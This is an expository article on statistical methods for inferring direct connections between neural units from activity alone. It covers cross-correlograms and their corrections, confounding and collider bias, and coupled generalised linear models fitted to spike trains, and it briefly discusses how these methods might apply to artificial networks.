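# Inferring direct dependencies between neural network units from activations alone: cross-correlograms, generalised linear models and their transfer from spike trains

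## Direct connection, indirect path and shared cause

Neural networks, in brains and in computers, consist of many simple units that act on one another. From recordings of the units, a researcher can easily compute which ones rise and fall together, but it is harder to find out which act on which. Two neurons may fire together because one excites the other directly, because one excites a third that excites the other, or because an outside source drives both. Neuroscientists have statistical methods that use recorded activity to distinguish these cases. This leaves open whether the same methods would work on the hidden units of an artificial network, using only their recorded activations and without changing the network.

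If the recording includes every cause of a unit and the regression has the right form, regressing that unit on the others can return the connections into it. In *The lure of misleading causal statements in functional connectivity research*, Mehler and Kording (2018) accept this for neurons, provided that experimenters record all of them, that the neurons are noisy, and that the experimenters know how a neuron turns input into output. They then argue that no brain recording comes close to meeting these conditions. If the recording omits a shared cause, the regression produces a connection that does not exist. If the model has the wrong form, it removes only part of a third unit's influence and assigns the rest to other units. If two units are near-copies of each other, the data barely constrain how to split an effect between them, and if one is an exact function of the other, there may be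 no unique answer.

Researchers have begun to draw such maps for language models. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025), inspired by brain networks built from correlations, relates the functional topology of a model's neurons to how well the model generates language. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) correlate the activity of attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information between words, and identify common input as the main artefact.

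### Spikes, activations and units

A neuron collects signals from other neurons and, when their total passes a threshold, sends out a brief electrical pulse called a spike. Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, in *Neuronal Dynamics*, put the pulse at about 100 millivolts and 1 to 2 milliseconds. All the spikes of one neuron look alike, so only their number and timing matter. A spike train is the list of those times. Spikes pass between neurons at junctions called synapses. A single neuron in the vertebrate cortex often sends its spikes to more than 10,000 others, but one spike at one synapse moves the receiving neuron's voltage by only about 1 millivolt. The threshold lies 20 to 30 millivolts above rest, and some 20 to 50 spikes have to arrive within a short window before the receiver fires. A synapse therefore appears in a recording, if at all, as a small change in the odds that the second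 neuron fires soon after the first.

An artificial unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function to produce its activation. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) gives the example of a unit with inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and a bias of 0.5. The sum is 0.87, which an S-shaped function turns into an activation of 0.70. A hidden unit sits in a layer between the network's input and its output, and in the standard design it receives the activation of every unit in the previous layer.

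In this simple design, each input gives one number per unit, with no pulse and no clock. A recording is a table with a row for each input and a column for each unit. In a language model, each row is for a token, which is a word or a piece of one. A "unit" can be a biological neuron, a hidden neuron, an attention head or a feature that researchers extract from a model's activations.

### Wiring, correlation and influence

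Neuroscientists use "connectivity" for three different things. Sporns (2007), in *Brain connectivity*, distinguishes anatomical connectivity, the physical links; functional connectivity, any statistical dependence between the activity of two units; and effective connectivity, the causal effect of one unit on another. Functional connectivity has no direction, and an analyst can compute it for any two units, whether or not a physical link joins them. Mehler and Kording say that A causally influences B if perturbing A would change B. They think the vocabulary does harm because "connectivity" suggests a link between two places when the measured quantity is a correlation, and they quote an earlier paper of Kording's as an example of this misleading usage.

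In a language model, the physical connections are the weights. Li and colleagues compute structural connectivity between two attention heads from the weights alone, by measuring how strongly the earlier head writes into the directions that the later head reads. They compute functional connectivity from the correlation between the two heads' activity over a large body of text.

Neurons can also be physically connected without a detectable causal influence, or influence each other without a direct connection. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues used light to stimulate neurons in the head of this worm one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs in 113 animals. About 6% of the pairs passed their strict test for a response. A large fraction of the pairs joined directly by a synapse did not respond, while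 other pairs responded without a direct connection, in some cases because neurons also release signalling molecules that drift to their neighbours. The shortest path through the wiring between neurons in a responding pair averaged 2.1 steps. Randi and colleagues call these pairs "functionally connected", but they measured causal influence over all routes combined, not correlation.

In artificial networks, the most common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs zero whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is negative. If an input leaves that sum well below zero, a small change in an upstream activation has no effect on the output, even when the connecting weight is large. Magrans de Abril, Yoshimoto and Doya (2017), in *Connectivity Inference from Neural Recording Data*, describe a similar problem in biological networks, where a synapse can go undetected because the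 source neuron is silent or because other neurons are strongly inhibiting the receiving neuron.

These methods aim to identify direct dependencies rather than influence in general. A direct dependency of B on A is influence that passes through no other unit in the chosen set. An indirect dependency passes through at least one of them. Common input is a third source that drives both A and B and so correlates them without any connection between them. Whether a dependency is direct depends on the chosen set, because dropping a unit from the set can turn an indirect dependency into a direct one. Nykamp (2007), in *A mathematical framework for inferring connectivity in probabilistic neuronal networks*, accepts this and counts a two-step chain through an unmeasured neuron as a causal connection between the two measured ones. For artificial units, "direct" has several competing meanings even when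 the recording is complete.

### A shared cause and a chain, in numbers

Three units are enough to show how the separation works. Let C, e_A and e_B be independent random quantities, each with variance 1, and let

A = C + e_A

B = C + e_B

C is the shared cause, and e_A and e_B are variation private to each unit. A does not influence B, but A and B each have variance 2 and their covariance is 1, so their correlation is 0.5 and regressing B on A gives a slope of 1/2. Someone who recorded only A and B would see this dependence and might well infer a connection from A to B.

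Now add C to the regression. The slope on A then measures how B changes with A among cases that have the same C, which is what conditioning on C means. Pearl (2013), in *Linear Models*, gives the formula for one extra variable. Written with variances and covariances it is

slope on A = [var(C) · cov(A,B) − cov(B,C) · cov(A,C)] / [var(A) · var(C) − cov(A,C)²]

Here the slope on A is (1·1 − 1·1) / (2·1 − 1) = 0. Exchanging A and C in the formula gives a slope of 1 on C. Both slopes are correct, because B is C plus noise, with no contribution from A.

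Including C in the regression preserves a real connection between A and B. Suppose that A also inhibits B, so that B = C − 0.3A + e_B. Regressing B on A alone now gives a slope of +0.2, which has the wrong sign because the positive correlation from the shared cause outweighs the inhibition. With C included, the slope on A is −0.3, the correct value. Mehler and Kording warn of the same reversal when the hidden third factor is a brain state, such as attention, that raises one neuron's activity and lowers the other's.

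In a chain, A drives C and C drives B. Let A have variance 1, and let C = A + e_C and B = C + e_B, with noise of variance 1 in each. Regressing B on A gives a slope of 1, which here reflects a real effect, since raising A by one raises B by one. Adding C to the regression reduces the slope on A to 0, because A affects B only through C. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, call the first slope the total effect and the second the direct effect. A regression meant to estimate the total effect should leave C out.

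Spike times help less than one would hope, even though a cause comes before its effect. Nykamp points out that a shared source with unequal delays can look like a one-way connection. If C reaches A after 2 milliseconds and B after 5, then B tends to fire 3 milliseconds after A, and a cross-correlogram (a histogram of one neuron's firing times around each spike of the other) will have a peak where a synapse from A to B would produce one. Conditioning on C at the right delays would remove the peak. The generalised linear models that neuroscientists fit to spike trains condition on many neurons at once in this way to predict B's firing rate or probability.

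### When conditioning creates the link

It would be natural to conclude that an analyst should condition on everything available. That is a mistake, and a common one. Let A and B be independent with variance 1, and let a third unit D add them up:

D = A + B + noise of variance 1

Regressing B on A correctly gives a slope of 0, but regressing B on A and D together gives A a slope of −0.5. In cases where D is exactly average, a high A must be offset by B and the noise, the other terms in the sum. B and the noise vary equally, so B accounts for half of the offset on average. High A therefore goes with low B in those cases, even though neither unit affects the other.

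Statisticians call this collider bias, Berkson's paradox or "explaining away". Pearl notes in a footnote that experienced reviewers at reputable journals have rejected papers because they did not believe such a bias could arise.

This matters a lot for networks, where units that sum other units are common. Partial correlation is a popular correction for third-party effects, and an analyst can compute it for every pair at once by inverting the covariance matrix. Biswas and Shlizerman (2021), in *Statistical Perspective on Functional and Causal Neural Connectomics*, present it as the remedy for plain correlation's sensitivity to third parties. It gives 0 for the shared cause and for the chain. But because it holds every other recorded unit fixed, including D, it gives −0.5 for the pair that feeds D.

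A regression that looks for a unit's direct inputs should therefore condition on causes that come before that unit and never on effects that come after it. In the chain, the regression for B should include C, which comes after A but before B, and leave out D, which comes after B. Cinelli and colleagues show that including a later unit fed by A alone introduces no bias and only reduces precision somewhat, so the rule is slightly stricter than necessary, but an analyst who does not yet know the wiring cannot tell which later units are harmless.

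The rule is easy to follow in an artificial network whose layers run in one direction, because the order of the layers is known. Brains have loops, so a neuron can be both a cause and an effect of another, and the analyst has to separate causes from effects by time instead. Nykamp's model does this by making the chance of a spike in one time bin depend only on activity in earlier bins. This requires a recording fast enough to put a cause and its effect in different bins. Magrans de Abril and colleagues mention an imaging study that captured 80% of a zebrafish brain, around a hundred thousand neurons, at 0.8 frames a second. Each frame lasted more than a second, long enough for a signal to cross many synapses, so causes and effects landed in the same measurement.

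Preceding both A and B also doesn't guarantee that a unit is safe to include in the regression. Cinelli and colleagues describe a unit Z that precedes both but shares one unrecorded cause with A and another with B. Suppose A has no effect on B, every source and noise term has variance 1, and each unit is the sum of its inputs. If Z has no effect on B, regressing B on A alone gives the correct slope of 0, but including Z changes the slope on A to −0.2, because Z is a common effect of the two hidden causes. If Z does feed B, the slope on A is 0.5 without Z and −0.2 with it, so no choice among the recorded units recovers the true value of 0. Recording the two hidden causes as well would fix this.

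Even when all three units are recorded, regression also cannot distinguish the chain from A through C to B from a shared cause in which C has variance 2, A is half of C plus noise of variance 0.5, and B is C plus noise of variance 1. The two systems have the same variances and covariances. If the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), their full distributions are the same too, so no amount of passive recording can distinguish them. Regression correctly finds no direct dependency of B on A in either system, but it cannot determine whether A influences B at all. An intervention can, because setting A by hand removes the influence of whatever normally drives it. Raising A by one then raises B by one in the chain but leaves B unchanged under the shared cause.

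## Cross-correlograms and what their corrections remove

To build a cross-correlogram, an analyst picks one neuron as the reference and notes, for each of its spikes, how much earlier or later every spike of a second neuron (the target) came. The cross-correlogram is a histogram of those differences, usually in bins of 1 millisecond. Let S₁(t) be 1 if the reference fires in bin t and 0 if it does not, and let S₂(t) be the same for the target. The count at lag τ is

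C(τ) = Σₜ S₁(t) · S₂(t + τ)

If the reference fires at 10 and 50 milliseconds and the target at 13 and 53, the histogram has two counts at a lag of +3 and one each at +43 and −37. Over a long recording, the accidental pairings spread evenly across the lags, while a recurring lag produces a peak.

The method goes back to *Neuronal Spike Trains and Stochastic Point Processes* (Perkel, Gerstein and Moore, 1967), which showed how to test whether two neurons fire independently and how to diagnose the source of any dependence. Aertsen and Gerstein later listed the sources as a stimulus that modulates both neurons, input from unrecorded neurons, and a direct connection between the two.

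### What a synapse looks like

An excitatory synapse should produce a peak a few milliseconds to one side of zero, and an inhibitory synapse a dip. The side shows the direction of the connection, because the receiving neuron fires (or falls silent) after the sending neuron fires. Platkiewicz, Saccomano and colleagues (2019), in *Monosynaptic inference via finely-timed spikes*, put the usual lag at 2 to 3 milliseconds and the width of the peak at about 1 millisecond. Their standard model neuron, with a fixed firing threshold, could not produce peaks as sharp as those in recordings from the mouse hippocampus. They had to let the threshold follow the voltage, so that the model responds mainly to sudden rises in voltage.

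Common input tends to produce a peak that is centred on zero and wider than the peak from a direct synapse. Suppose a spike from a third neuron reaches A and B at the same moment, and each fires after its own random delay. Neither neuron consistently leads, so the peak sits at zero. It is wider because the gap between the two spikes depends on two random delays, while a synapse from A to B would contribute only one. In one simulation in *Correlations Without Synchrony*, Brody (1999) gave two neurons copies of the same spike train and shifted every spike at random with a standard deviation of 12 milliseconds, so the gaps between matching spikes had a standard deviation of about 17 milliseconds. For pairs of neurons in macaque visual cortex, *Correlated Neuronal Response*, by Bair, Zohary and Koch, attributes peaks on the order of ten milliseconds wide to common input.

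These are tendencies, and they fail when the delays are unequal, as in Nykamp's example of a source that reaches A before B. If the source is a single neuron that drives both reliably, the shifted peak can also be narrow.

### A weak synapse in an hour of data

Suppose a reference neuron and a target neuron each fire at 5 Hz for an hour. The reference neuron produces 18,000 spikes, and the target has a 0.005 probability of firing in any given millisecond, so each 1-millisecond bin contains about 90 counts by chance. If both neurons fire at random and at constant rates, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so the standard deviation is √90, or about 9.5.

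A synapse that produces one extra target spike for every 200 reference spikes would add 90 spikes over the hour. Split evenly between two bins, they raise each count from 90 to 135, which is about 4.7 standard deviations above chance and easy to detect. In six minutes of the same recording, each bin would have 9 chance counts with a standard deviation of 3, and the synapse would add 4.5 counts, or 1.5 standard deviations. Roughly one bin in fifteen would be that high by chance. The signal grows in proportion to the recording time and the noise only with its square root, so ten times the data improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about 3.2.

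Inhibition can't lower a bin's spike count below zero, which limits how large its effect can appear. In the six-minute recording, even a synapse that silenced the target completely would lower a bin only from 9 to 0, or 3 standard deviations. False alarms also increase with the number of pairs tested. A hundred neurons have 9,900 directed pairs, so a test with a false alarm rate of one in a thousand would detect about ten connections in a recording that had none.

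This calculation assumes constant firing rates, but neurons in a living brain speed up and slow down together, which bends the whole correlogram. More data makes the problem worse, because the bend grows in proportion to the recording time and soon becomes much larger than the Poisson noise. Tsubo and Shinomoto (2024), in *Nondifferentiable activity in the brain*, applied the constant-rate test to 242 neurons from a freely moving rat. The test detected 7,103 connections among 58,322 directed pairs, or 12%, many of which they consider spurious. The corrections below all replace the flat baseline of 90 with a better estimate of the correlogram expected without the synapse.

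### The shift predictor

If the same stimulus was presented many times, the analyst can easily estimate the part of the correlogram that the stimulus explains by pairing the reference's spikes from one presentation with the target's spikes from another. A spike in one presentation cannot have caused a spike in a different one, so any peak in this second correlogram comes from the timing of the stimulus. The analyst subtracts the second correlogram, called the shift predictor, from the ordinary one.

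Brody uses a less noisy version, the shuffle corrector, which averages over every possible pairing. It is the correlogram of the two neurons' average responses. With P₁(t) and P₂(t) for those averages and angle brackets for an average over presentations, the corrected correlogram is

V(τ) = ⟨C(τ)⟩ − Σₜ P₁(t) · P₂(t + τ)

The subtraction removes whatever the stimulus evokes in the same way each time, but not the input from other neurons that varies from one presentation to the next. The method depends on such variation, because V would be zero at every lag in a network that responded identically to every repeat, whatever its connections.

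The correction assumes that the average response describes each trial. Brody simulated a case where this assumption fails. Two neurons fired independently of each other, but both responses shifted together by a random amount on each trial, with a standard deviation of 15 milliseconds. The shared shift didn't change the gaps between the two neurons' spikes, so the raw correlogram stayed the same. But it smeared out the average responses, which made the corrector lower and wider. Subtracting this corrector left a peak about 50 milliseconds wide with a shallow dip on either side.

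Changes in excitability have a similar effect. Suppose two unconnected neurons each fire 10 spikes on half of the trials and 30 on the other half, always high or low together. The raw correlogram contains on average (10 × 10 + 30 × 30) / 2 = 500 spike pairs per trial. The corrector, built from the average of 20 spikes each, contains 400. The remaining 100 pairs form a peak even though the neurons are unconnected. Brody proves that the corrected counts summed over all lags equal the covariance of the two neurons' spike counts across trials. A large positive sum therefore suggests that the animal's state drifted during the experiment, as does a similar peak in each neuron's correlogram with itself.

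How much this matters for finding synapses depends on the width of the responses. Peaks from shared latency or excitability are about as wide as the responses to the stimulus, which lasted tens of milliseconds or more in these simulations. A synaptic peak lasts only one or two milliseconds, so the simulations weaken claims of loose synchrony more than claims of a synapse. But Harrison, Amarasingham and Kass point out in *Statistical Identification of Synchronous Spiking* that spike timing is much more precise in some parts of the nervous system, especially the periphery. Small shared changes in latency there could leave a peak nearly as narrow as a synaptic one.

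### Jitter and the separation of timescales

Jitter correction needs no repeated stimulus. The analyst cuts the recording into windows of, say, 10 milliseconds and moves each target spike to a random position within its own window, which keeps the number of spikes per window the same. *Closed Form Jitter Analysis of Neuronal Spike Trains* (2015) adds the practical rule that no two spikes may land in the same bin. The analyst then recomputes the correlogram and repeats the procedure, perhaps a thousand times. The average of the jittered versions estimates the correlogram expected without fine timing, and the analyst tests the observed count against their spread. If none of a thousand versions reaches the observed count, the p-value is 1/1,001.

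Jittering preserves changes in firing rate that are slow compared with the window, so subtraction removes them, including those caused by a slow stimulus and the drifts in latency and excitability that defeat the shift predictor. Anything faster than the window remains in the corrected correlogram, whether or not a synapse caused it. Harrison and colleagues simulated two unconnected neurons that shared a state, high firing or low firing, with an even chance of flipping every 1,000, 100, 10 or 1 milliseconds. The four correlograms have the same shape once the time axis is rescaled. Jittering in 20-millisecond windows preserves the slowest coupling almost intact, so the correction subtracts it. The same jittering destroys the 1-millisecond coupling, which stays in the corrected correlogram as a narrow peak even though no synapse connects the neurons.

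Inferring that a fast correlation is synaptic requires a further assumption, which Platkiewicz and colleagues call the separation of timescales. They treat each target spike as either background or synaptic. Background spikes may depend on anything, as long as every placement within a window is equally likely given the number of background spikes in each window. Synaptic spikes follow a reference spike at a fixed short lag. They want to estimate how many spikes at the peak would vanish if someone deleted the synapse and left everything else the same.

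Simple subtraction underestimates that number, because jittering also moves the synaptic spikes and some of them land back at the synaptic lag by luck. With 1-millisecond bins, 10-millisecond windows and one reference spike per window, a tenth of them do. If the synapse caused 100 spikes, subtraction gives about 90. Platkiewicz and colleagues correct for this with

θ = (S − r·n/Δ) / (1 − r/Δ)

where S is the observed count at the synaptic lag, n is the number of target spikes in windows that contain a reference spike, r is the average number of reference spikes in those windows, and Δ is the window length in bins. Here the denominator is 0.9, which restores the estimate to 100.

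The choice of window matters more than this bias. In simulations with a background that changed every 10 milliseconds, the estimate was accurate for windows of 10 milliseconds or less and biased for longer ones. A window ten times too long did about as badly as one that spanned the whole recording. But shorter windows reduce the power to detect a synapse, and detection collapses when the window approaches the duration of the synaptic effect. A good window is longer than the synaptic effect but shorter than the background's timescale, if there is a gap between the two. Platkiewicz and colleagues concede that experimenters have at best a rough idea of the background's timescale, and recommend checking how the conclusions change with the window.

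The best evidence for such a gap comes from stimulation. Platkiewicz and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in awake mice in which researchers stimulated a single hippocampal neuron through a nearby electrode to make its spike times independent of the surrounding network. The target neuron still fired extra spikes a few milliseconds later, which is hard to explain by common input. However, the stimulation only partly decoupled the neuron from the network. In *A causal inference approach of monosynapses from spike trains*, Saccomano, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) simulated a version of this test with light-sensitive neurons and found that strong confounding remained even under strong stimulation.

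Some shared activity also appears to be too fast for the assumption. Many correlograms in the rat data of Tsubo and Shinomoto have a sharp point, or cusp, at zero. They show mathematically that smooth shared oscillations cannot produce a cusp. It requires a shared drive that changes abruptly, such as a firing rate that jumps between high and low. When they jittered the spikes by only a few milliseconds, the matching cusp in the neurons' summed activity collapsed into a smooth hump, so some of the background varied on nearly the timescale of a synapse. A cusp's centre at zero helps distinguish it from a synapse's effect, but its flanks extend to the lags where that effect would appear.

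Even where the timescales separate, the correlogram can be ambiguous about the synapse, because it sums counts over the whole recording and so hides changes in the background and bursts in the sending neuron. Saccomano and colleagues constructed two systems with the same correlogram but different causal structures, and another two with different correlograms but the same number of spikes caused by the synapse.

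### Smoothing and curve fitting

An analyst can also estimate the background by smoothing the correlogram itself, without moving any spikes. If jittering moves each spike by a random amount drawn uniformly from a range around its original time, the average jittered correlogram is the raw one smoothed over that range. Smoothing gives this average directly, but it has the same bias as jittering, because a peak raises its own baseline.

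A hollow kernel reduces the bias by giving little or no weight to the centre of the smoothing range. In the hour-long example above, the two synaptic bins hold 135 counts each and the others about 90. A plain average over 11 bins, centred on one of the two, gives a baseline of 98 and an apparent excess of 37. Leaving out the central bin and its two neighbours brings the baseline back to 90 and the excess to the correct 45. The analyst then calculates the probability that a Poisson count with that baseline would be at least as high as the observed one. The method assumes that the background is nearly straight across the kernel, which is false near a cusp. It also assumes that the synaptic peak or dip fits inside the hole, and a slow inhibitory dip may be too wide.

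GLMCC replaces the fixed smoothing rule with a fitted model. Kobayashi, Kurita and colleagues (2019), in *Reconstructing neuronal circuitry from parallel spike trains*, describe the correlogram of one pair, within about 50 milliseconds of zero, as

c(t) = exp[a(t) + J₁₂·f(t) + J₂₁·f(−t)]

The function a(t) is the slow background. The function f(t) is the assumed shape of a synaptic effect, which is zero until the transmission delay has passed, then jumps to 1 and decays over a few milliseconds or less. J₁₂ and J₂₁ are the strengths of the connections in the two directions, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. The fit maximises the probability of the observed counts minus a penalty on steep slopes in a(t). Including a broad wave in a(t) adds little to the penalty, so the fit assigns it there. Including a sudden step at a lag of 2 milliseconds would add a lot, so the fit assigns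 the step to one of the connection strengths.

The test for a connection uses the same Poisson reasoning as the hour-long example. At a significance level of 0.001, Kobayashi and colleagues accept a connection if

|J| > 5.16 / √(τ · T · λ₁ · λ₂)

where τ is the decay time of the synaptic effect, T the length of the recording, and λ₁ and λ₂ the two firing rates. For an hour at 5 Hz and a decay time of 1 millisecond, the threshold is about 0.54, which means that the synapse has to raise the target's firing rate by some 70% at the onset of its effect. By a conversion that they calibrated on simulated neurons, this corresponds to an excitatory synapse that moves the target's voltage by about 1.4 millivolts. A typical cortical synapse, at about 1 millivolt, would need two hours, and one of half a millivolt would need eight. If both neurons fired at only 1 Hz, the 1-millivolt synapse would take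 50 hours.

The same calculation gives only 7 minutes for an inhibitory synapse of 1 millivolt at 5 Hz, which seems to contradict the point that inhibition has a floor. Kobayashi and colleagues explain that their simulated inhibition lasts longer than excitation and so removes more spikes in total, but acknowledge that other studies found inhibition harder to detect.

GLMCC also assumes a smooth background, and a cusp at zero lag violates that assumption. Since the background term a(t) cannot bend sharply there, the model may fit the cusp with its synaptic terms instead. Tsubo and Shinomoto therefore removed the slope penalty at zero in a version called ShinGLMCC. On the 242 rat neurons, where the constant-rate test had reported 7,103 connections, GLMCC reported 779 and ShinGLMCC 529, with only about 320 in common. The true wiring of those neurons is unknown, so these counts can't be used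 to judge which version is more accurate. But removing the penalty at that one point eliminated more than half of GLMCC's connections and added about 200 others, which suggests that many of the inferred synapses are borderline.

### Two neurons at a time

The corrections so far use only the spikes of the two neurons in a pair and, for the shift predictor, the timing of the stimulus, so they don't account for a third neuron. Suppose that C excites B strongly, adding one spike of B for every 20 spikes of C, and that A has no connection to B but fires in the same millisecond as C on one in ten of its own spikes. Each spike of A is then followed by an average of 1/10 × 1/20 = 1/200 extra spikes of B, with the lag and width expected from a real synapse. This is the same signal as that of the weak synapse in the hour-long example. The shift predictor leaves it in unless the stimulus sets the timing,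 and jitter, smoothing and GLMCC leave it in because it is fast.

Synchrony of this kind is common among neighbouring neurons. Liew, Pala and colleagues, in *Inferring thalamocortical monosynaptic connectivity in vivo*, recorded from rats and mice along the pathway that carries signals from the whiskers through the thalamus to the cortex. They found that a more active network produces more spikes for the test, but nearby neurons also synchronise more, which makes connected and unconnected pairs harder to tell apart. Kobayashi and colleagues found more false connections in a simulated network than chance would produce, and suspect that indirect routes through unsampled neurons caused the excess.

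Recording C as well would not change the result for A and B, because C's spikes do not enter the formula. To condition on C, the analyst needs a model that predicts B from A and C together.

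## Generalised linear models with coupling terms

A generalised linear model (GLM) of a spike train predicts how likely a neuron is to fire at each moment from what happened just before. Unlike GLMCC, which fits a similar formula to one pair's correlogram, it works on the spikes themselves and can take in every recorded neuron at once. The analyst divides the recording into bins of about 1 millisecond, short enough that no neuron fires twice in one bin. Let Sⱼ(t) be 1 if neuron j fires in bin t and 0 if it does not. The firing rate λᵢ(t) of neuron i then follows

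log λᵢ(t) = bᵢ + kᵢ · x(t) + Σ_τ hᵢ(τ) · Sᵢ(t − τ) + Σ_{j≠i} Σ_τ wᵢⱼ(τ) · Sⱼ(t − τ)

where the lag τ starts at one bin.

The baseline bᵢ sets the firing rate of neuron i without other influences. The vector x(t) holds the recent stimulus, such as the brightness of each pixel over the last quarter of a second, and the stimulus filter kᵢ weights each value. The history filter hᵢ describes how a neuron's own spike changes its later firing. It is strongly negative at the shortest lags, because a neuron cannot fire again immediately after a spike. The coupling filter wᵢⱼ describes how a spike of neuron j changes the log firing rate of neuron i over the next milliseconds. If wᵢⱼ is zero at every lag, the model contains no direct dependency of i on j.

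Coupling terms add to the logarithm of the firing rate, so they multiply the rate itself. A coupling of 0.69 doubles the rate and one of −0.69 halves it, while two neurons that each triple the rate raise it ninefold if they fire together. The weak synapse in the hour-long example raised two bins of the correlogram from 90 counts to 135, which corresponds to a coupling filter of log(135/90), or about 0.41, at those two lags.

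The filters begin at a lag of one bin because the model predicts each bin from earlier ones. *Probabilistic Encoding Models for Multivariate Neural Data* (2019) points out that such a model cannot represent a correlation between neurons that fire in the same bin.

### Removing the false link from A to B

The previous section ended with a neuron C that excites B, and a neuron A that has no connection to B but fires in the same millisecond as C on one in ten of its own spikes. Suppose that A and C each fire at 5 Hz, and that B fires with a probability of 0.005 per millisecond unless C has just fired. C's synapse adds one spike of B for every 20 spikes of C, split between two bins, so it raises B's probability to 0.030 in each. An hour of recording would then contain, on average:

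| Which neurons fired | Occasions | Spikes of B in each of the two bins | Probability that B fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| A without C | 16,200 | 81 | 0.005 |
| C without A | 16,200 | 486 | 0.030 |
| A and C together | 1,800 | 54 | 0.030 |

A model that includes A but leaves out C has to give all 18,000 spikes of A the same effect. These spikes precede 81 + 54 = 135 spikes of B in each bin, so the fit gives A a coupling of about 0.4, as if it had a weak synapse onto B. With C in the model, a coupling of log 6 (about 1.8) from C and zero from A matches all three rows. Any other value for A would make the prediction wrong for the 16,200 times A fired alone.

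Those occasions let us distinguish A's effect on B from C's. If A and C always fired together, the first two rows would be empty, and we could not tell from the data which of them excites B.

In a chain from A through C to B, including C's spikes at the right lags removes A's coupling in the same way.

Using only earlier bins also protects the model from the collider bias described in the first section, as long as the model includes the target's own past. Suppose that B excites another neuron, D. When D spikes, B tends to have just fired and is briefly unable to fire again. Without a history filter for B, that pause would appear in the fit as inhibition of B by D. Chen and Yang (2026), in *Inferring effective neuronal circuits via network flux counting*, report a similar effect with a different method, which counts how often a network moves from one firing pattern to another. In a simulated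 chain of three neurons, the method found weak inhibitory links running backwards, which Chen and Yang think reflect this pause after a spike.

### Fitting the model

Statisticians were already fitting such models in 1988. One version treated a neuron as firing when the sum of its inputs crosses a random threshold, and estimated the size of synaptic effects from spike times recorded in the sea hare *Aplysia*. Another added the inputs to the firing rate directly instead of to its logarithm, and correctly identified small simulated networks that correlation methods could not. Both used maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the recorded spikes most probable. For the GLM above, the quantity to maximise is

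log Lᵢ = Σ log λᵢ(t at each spike of i) − ∫ λᵢ(t) dt

The sum rewards a high predicted rate at the moments when the neuron fired, and the integral penalises a high rate everywhere else. If the rate is a constant λ and the neuron fires n times in T seconds, the expression becomes n log λ − λT, which peaks at the observed rate, λ = n/T.

*Reconstruction of recurrent synaptic connectivity of thousands of neurons* (Zaytsev, Morrison and Deger, 2015) explains why an analyst can fit each neuron separately. In the model, given the past, each neuron's chance of firing is independent of whether the others fire at the same moment. The log-likelihood of the whole network is therefore a sum with one term per neuron, and no two terms share a parameter. For a network of 1,000 neurons, the analyst can estimate the roughly one million possible connections in 1,000 separate fits of about 1,000 connections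 each.

The log-likelihood is also concave, meaning that it curves downwards or is flat in every direction, so a search that keeps climbing cannot get stuck on a lesser peak. This follows from the exponential form. Log λ is linear in the parameters, so the sum over spikes is linear too, and the integral that is subtracted from it curves upwards. *Maximum likelihood estimation of cascade point-process neural encoding models* (Paninski, 2004) gives a general condition: the function that turns the summed input into a rate must be convex (curving upwards or straight), and its logarithm must be concave. The exponential meets this condition, as does the ReLU of artificial networks, which rises in a straight line above zero, but an S-shaped rate function does not.

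Truccolo, Eden and colleagues (2005), in *A Point Process Framework for Relating Neural Spiking Activity to Spiking History*, note that the maximum of the likelihood is unique if it exists. It may not exist in a short recording. For example, if B never happens to fire exactly 1 millisecond after C, the likelihood keeps rising as the coupling at that lag falls towards minus infinity. Uniqueness also requires that no input be a weighted sum of the others. If two neurons had identical spike trains, the likelihood would depend only on the sum of their couplings, so every way of splitting that sum would fit equally well.

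Truccolo and colleagues showed that, in small enough time bins, the likelihood of a spike train has the same form as that of an ordinary Poisson regression. Standard software can therefore estimate the effects of the stimulus or behaviour, the neuron's own history and the activity of other neurons together, whereas earlier analyses had assessed them separately. They applied the method to motor cortex neurons in a monkey tracking a target with its hand, using the hand's velocity in place of a stimulus.

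With 26 other neurons and filters 50 milliseconds long, estimating a separate coupling for every millisecond of lag would take 1,300 parameters per target neuron. Analysts therefore usually build each filter as a weighted sum of a few fixed curves, called basis functions, and estimate only the weights. In *Spatio-temporal correlations and visual signalling in a complete neuronal population*, Pillow, Shlens and colleagues (2008) used smooth bumps that are narrow just after a spike and wider at longer lags. These can describe a sharp early effect and a slow tail with few parameters for the tail. Four bumps per coupling filter reduce the 1,300 parameters to 104.

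Even then, maximum likelihood almost never returns a coupling of exactly zero, because some chance pattern in the data will always make a small non-zero value fit slightly better. Pillow and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the log-likelihood in proportion to the total size of the coupling filters:

penalty = α · Σ_{j≠i} √(∫ wᵢⱼ(τ)² dτ)

The penalty grows at a constant rate as a filter moves away from zero, so a filter stays at zero unless it improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. Because the square root is taken over all of a filter's weights together, the weights of an unnecessary connection all become zero at once. In a recording of 27 cells, the penalty reduced the number of coupling filters from 702 to 243.

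They chose the penalty strength α by how well the model predicted spikes in held-out data. This guards against couplings that fit only noise, but not against all false connections. In the example above, if C were missing from the recording, a coupling from A to B would improve predictions even on new data. The penalty also shrinks real couplings and may remove weak ones.

### What the retinal model predicted

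Pillow and colleagues made an unusually complete recording of a small patch of macaque retina. They placed the patch on an array of electrodes, showed it a flickering random pattern, and recorded 27 ganglion cells, whose spikes carry visual signals out of the eye. The cells were of two types, ON and OFF parasol cells, which respond to increases and decreases in light respectively. The areas of the image they responded to tiled the region without gaps, which indicated that no parasol cell there was missing from the recording. The researchers fitted the model to seven minutes of spikes.

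The couplings mostly linked neighbours and weakened with distance. For one ON cell, a spike in a neighbouring ON cell briefly tripled its firing rate, while spikes in nearby OFF cells lowered it. Many ganglion cells respond one way to light at the centre of their receptive field and the opposite way to light in the surrounding region. This surround was smaller in the coupled model than in one without couplings, because part of the cell's apparent response to distant light was a correlation with its neighbours.

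Pillow and colleagues simulated spikes from the fitted model, and the simulated cells had the same cross-correlograms as the real ones for all 351 pairs. Without couplings, the model could not produce the sharp peaks. The shift predictor also lacked these peaks, so the stimulus had not caused them. They were noise correlations, the correlations between units that remain when the stimulus is exactly repeated.

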